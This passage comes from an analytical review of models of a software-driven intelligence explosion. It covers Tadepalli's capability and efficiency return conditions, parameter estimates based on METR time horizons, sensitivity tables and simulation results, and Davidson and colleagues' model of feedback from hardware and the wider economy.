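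In symbols, Tadepalli keeps the usual law of motion, with R as the research input. Efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−μ), so a 1% improvement in software raises efficiency by η% and reduces that share by μ%. Output cannot exceed L + X, which eventually grows as A^η. It also cannot exceed L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), the output with unlimited AI labour, which grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run R follows whichever grows more slowly. Putting this into the law of motion gives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration:

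- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that r be above 1, and the capability condition is new. In Eth and Davidson's estimate, greater ability could make up for slow progress in efficiency because new abilities doubled r, but here it cannot.

The model also allows an explosion without full automation. In its equations people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks quickly enough. Showing that some human work will remain is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. If AI did take over the last task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition.

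Tadepalli does not fully solve the Radford problem. If AI does a task better at the same cost, he counts that as efficiency, so many poor attempts at a task can still equal one excellent attempt. He considers this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but that depends on the task. Many cheap attempts at speeding up code may well be as good as one expensive attempt, but many poor judgements about which research direction to pursue are probably not as good as one excellent judgement.

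### From task lengths to a share of research

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The doubling time was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks.

To convert horizons into a share of research, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer tasks. He also assumes that the work-hours in long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. That fraction is 1 − 2^(−k), where k is a parameter. His main estimate of k is 1.31, which makes the fraction about 60%.

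The full calculation, with growth rates in natural logarithms, is

capability returns = (k × s × horizon growth) / ((1−σ) × growth in research staff)
= (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Here s is the share of horizon growth that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute to software. The rest came from larger training runs, which are not possible with fixed hardware. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, the value in Epoch's GATE model, because nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

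The estimate of 1.31 for k is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Tadepalli bases it on 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. Fitting the distribution to tasks above two hours instead of four lowers k to 0.73, and fitting it to tasks above one hour lowers k to 0.52. If task lengths truly followed a Pareto distribution, k would be about the same each time. If half of all research hours go into tasks longer than four hours, a 16-hour horizon would leave 8% of the work to people if k is 1.31, but 24% if k is 0.52.

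Missing data on long tasks probably pushes k upwards. METR estimated that 31 tasks in its set would take a person eight hours or more, but has measured times for only five of them. The fit therefore stops short of the tasks that matter most for automation, and it leaves out untimed tasks as if they didn't exist.

Counting tasks instead of work-hours also suggests that k is too high. If tasks follow a Pareto distribution, an index based on task counts should be 1 higher than one based on work-hours. Counting METR's tasks longer than four hours gives an index of 1.74, which implies a k of 0.74 instead of 1.31. Tadepalli also cites an index of 1.34 from GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, but warns that it is not directly comparable because it counts tasks. Converted to work-hours, it would be 0.34.

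| Change to the calculation | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Distribution fitted above two hours (k = 0.73) | 1.92 |
| Distribution fitted above one hour (k = 0.52) | 1.37 |
| Tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0) | 1.35 |
| k from GDPval, converted to work-hours (0.34) | 0.90 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 0.53 |

Most single changes leave capability returns above 1, so the conclusion has some margin. But METR chose the tasks in the sample for testing AI, and they may not represent how researchers at AI companies spend their time.

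The horizons are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Such noise matters little over several years of growth, but a systematic difference between tests and real work would matter more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's internal data show much slower growth on real research tasks between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns fall below 1 only if the horizon takes more than about 15 months to double, and four months of data from one company cannot show whether growth is that slow.

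METR's next round of tests suggests that whether AI can do a task depends on more than the task's length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore master long tasks while still failing at some short ones.

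If AI could never do 5% of research tasks, acceleration would eventually have to end. Before then, given enough AI labour, research output could grow about 2,000-fold if σ is 0.61, but only 20-fold if σ is 0. How much these tasks matter therefore depends mostly on σ, which nobody has measured.

### Efficiency at the threshold

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

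Unlike most earlier estimates of r, this one relies mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them. A study of open-model prices by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gets half of the weight. After adjusting for better hardware, they found that the inference compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. The evidence comes from a few models between April 2024 and November 2025. Three estimates based on training share the other half, including one that counts only gains that do not depend on scale.

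That last estimate is about a tenth of the others. If Tadepalli had left it out and kept the relative weights of the rest, efficiency returns would be about 1.26. If he had used only the price data, they would be 1.36. Either change would move the central estimate away from the threshold, but would also remove the only allowance for the possibility that past efficiency gains depended on training runs getting larger.

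The count of researchers matters at least as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole industry grew by only about 23% a year, which would put efficiency returns above 4. Ho and Whitfill treat experiment compute as a research input, which raises input growth to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80. Tadepalli uses staff at leading companies because his model is about labour, but this leaves out academic research, which Ho and Whitfill also found hard to count.

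### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of the six inputs at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

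The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend mostly downwards. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the capability condition holds, so slow efficiency growth prevents the explosion. In 7%, only the efficiency condition holds, and in the remaining 7%, neither does.

The 49% results mainly from an efficiency estimate that lies almost on the threshold. Dropping the lowest of the four efficiency estimates would raise the chance that the efficiency condition holds from 56% to roughly 70%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and "is not the probability" of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. A k below 1 would weaken that finding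 too.

Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

Tadepalli suggests that governments trying to slow AI progress should target efficiency, because cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out an explosion in the model. If the returns are at the top of the 95% interval, they would have to fall by about 60%. He does not explain how a regulator could limit these returns, and efficiency research also makes AI cheaper for ordinary users.

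Even when both conditions hold, the acceleration may be too slow to matter. With the lower returns at 1.07, doubling cumulative research raises the growth rate of software by only about 5% in the long run. A tenfold acceleration would take about 48 doublings and make AI roughly two quadrillion times as efficient, which is near the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden thought physically possible. Progress could speed up faster for a while as AI takes over tasks that only people could do, but the central estimate does not imply years of progress in a few months.

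The model also doesn't address the compute objection, because it counts chips only as hardware for running artificial researchers, not for experiments or training runs. Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and says his model cannot determine whether it would prevent an explosion. Counting experiment compute as an input and then holding it fixed, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower the central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.27, and even the top of the 95% interval to about 0.6. The 49% figure depends on experiments not being the constraint, so someone can accept it and still consider an explosion very unlikely.

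Tadepalli also leaves out the superhuman research taste on which Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast depends. Including it would make an explosion more likely. The analysis counts an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, and the price of reaching a fixed test score does not capture that improvement.

### Adding the rest of the economy

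Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model growth in hardware and the wider economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, research fields form a network in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

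A simplified case with two fields, software and chips, shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Let f be the percentage by which research input in a field rises when AI labour rises by 1%. It is 1 if AI does all the research and lower if people still do part of it. With a separate r for each field, growth accelerates if

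f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) > 1

If software has an r of 0.8 and its research is fully automated, it contributes 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, so software alone would not sustain an intelligence explosion. Davidson once estimated an r of about 5 for graphics processors. If f is only 0.05 for chip research, chips add 0.25, bringing the total to 1.05. A field with high returns can therefore push the total above 1 even if AI does little of its research. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

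Partial automation weakens each loop in proportion to f. If f for software were 0.5 in the example, the total would be 0.65, and f for chips would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.12 to restore acceleration. Assuming a constant f is also optimistic. When tasks are complementary, f falls towards zero as AI labour grows, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, the same kind of requirement as Tadepalli's capability condition.

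If hardware is fixed, chip research has no effect because nobody can install the better chips, and extra economic output can't be spent on more of the existing ones. Only the software term is left, so an explosion requires r for software to be above 1 even if AI does all the research, and higher still if AI does less than all of it. The six-year simulation is therefore not evidence for an explosion on fixed hardware. Six years is also long enough to design new chips and build factories for them.
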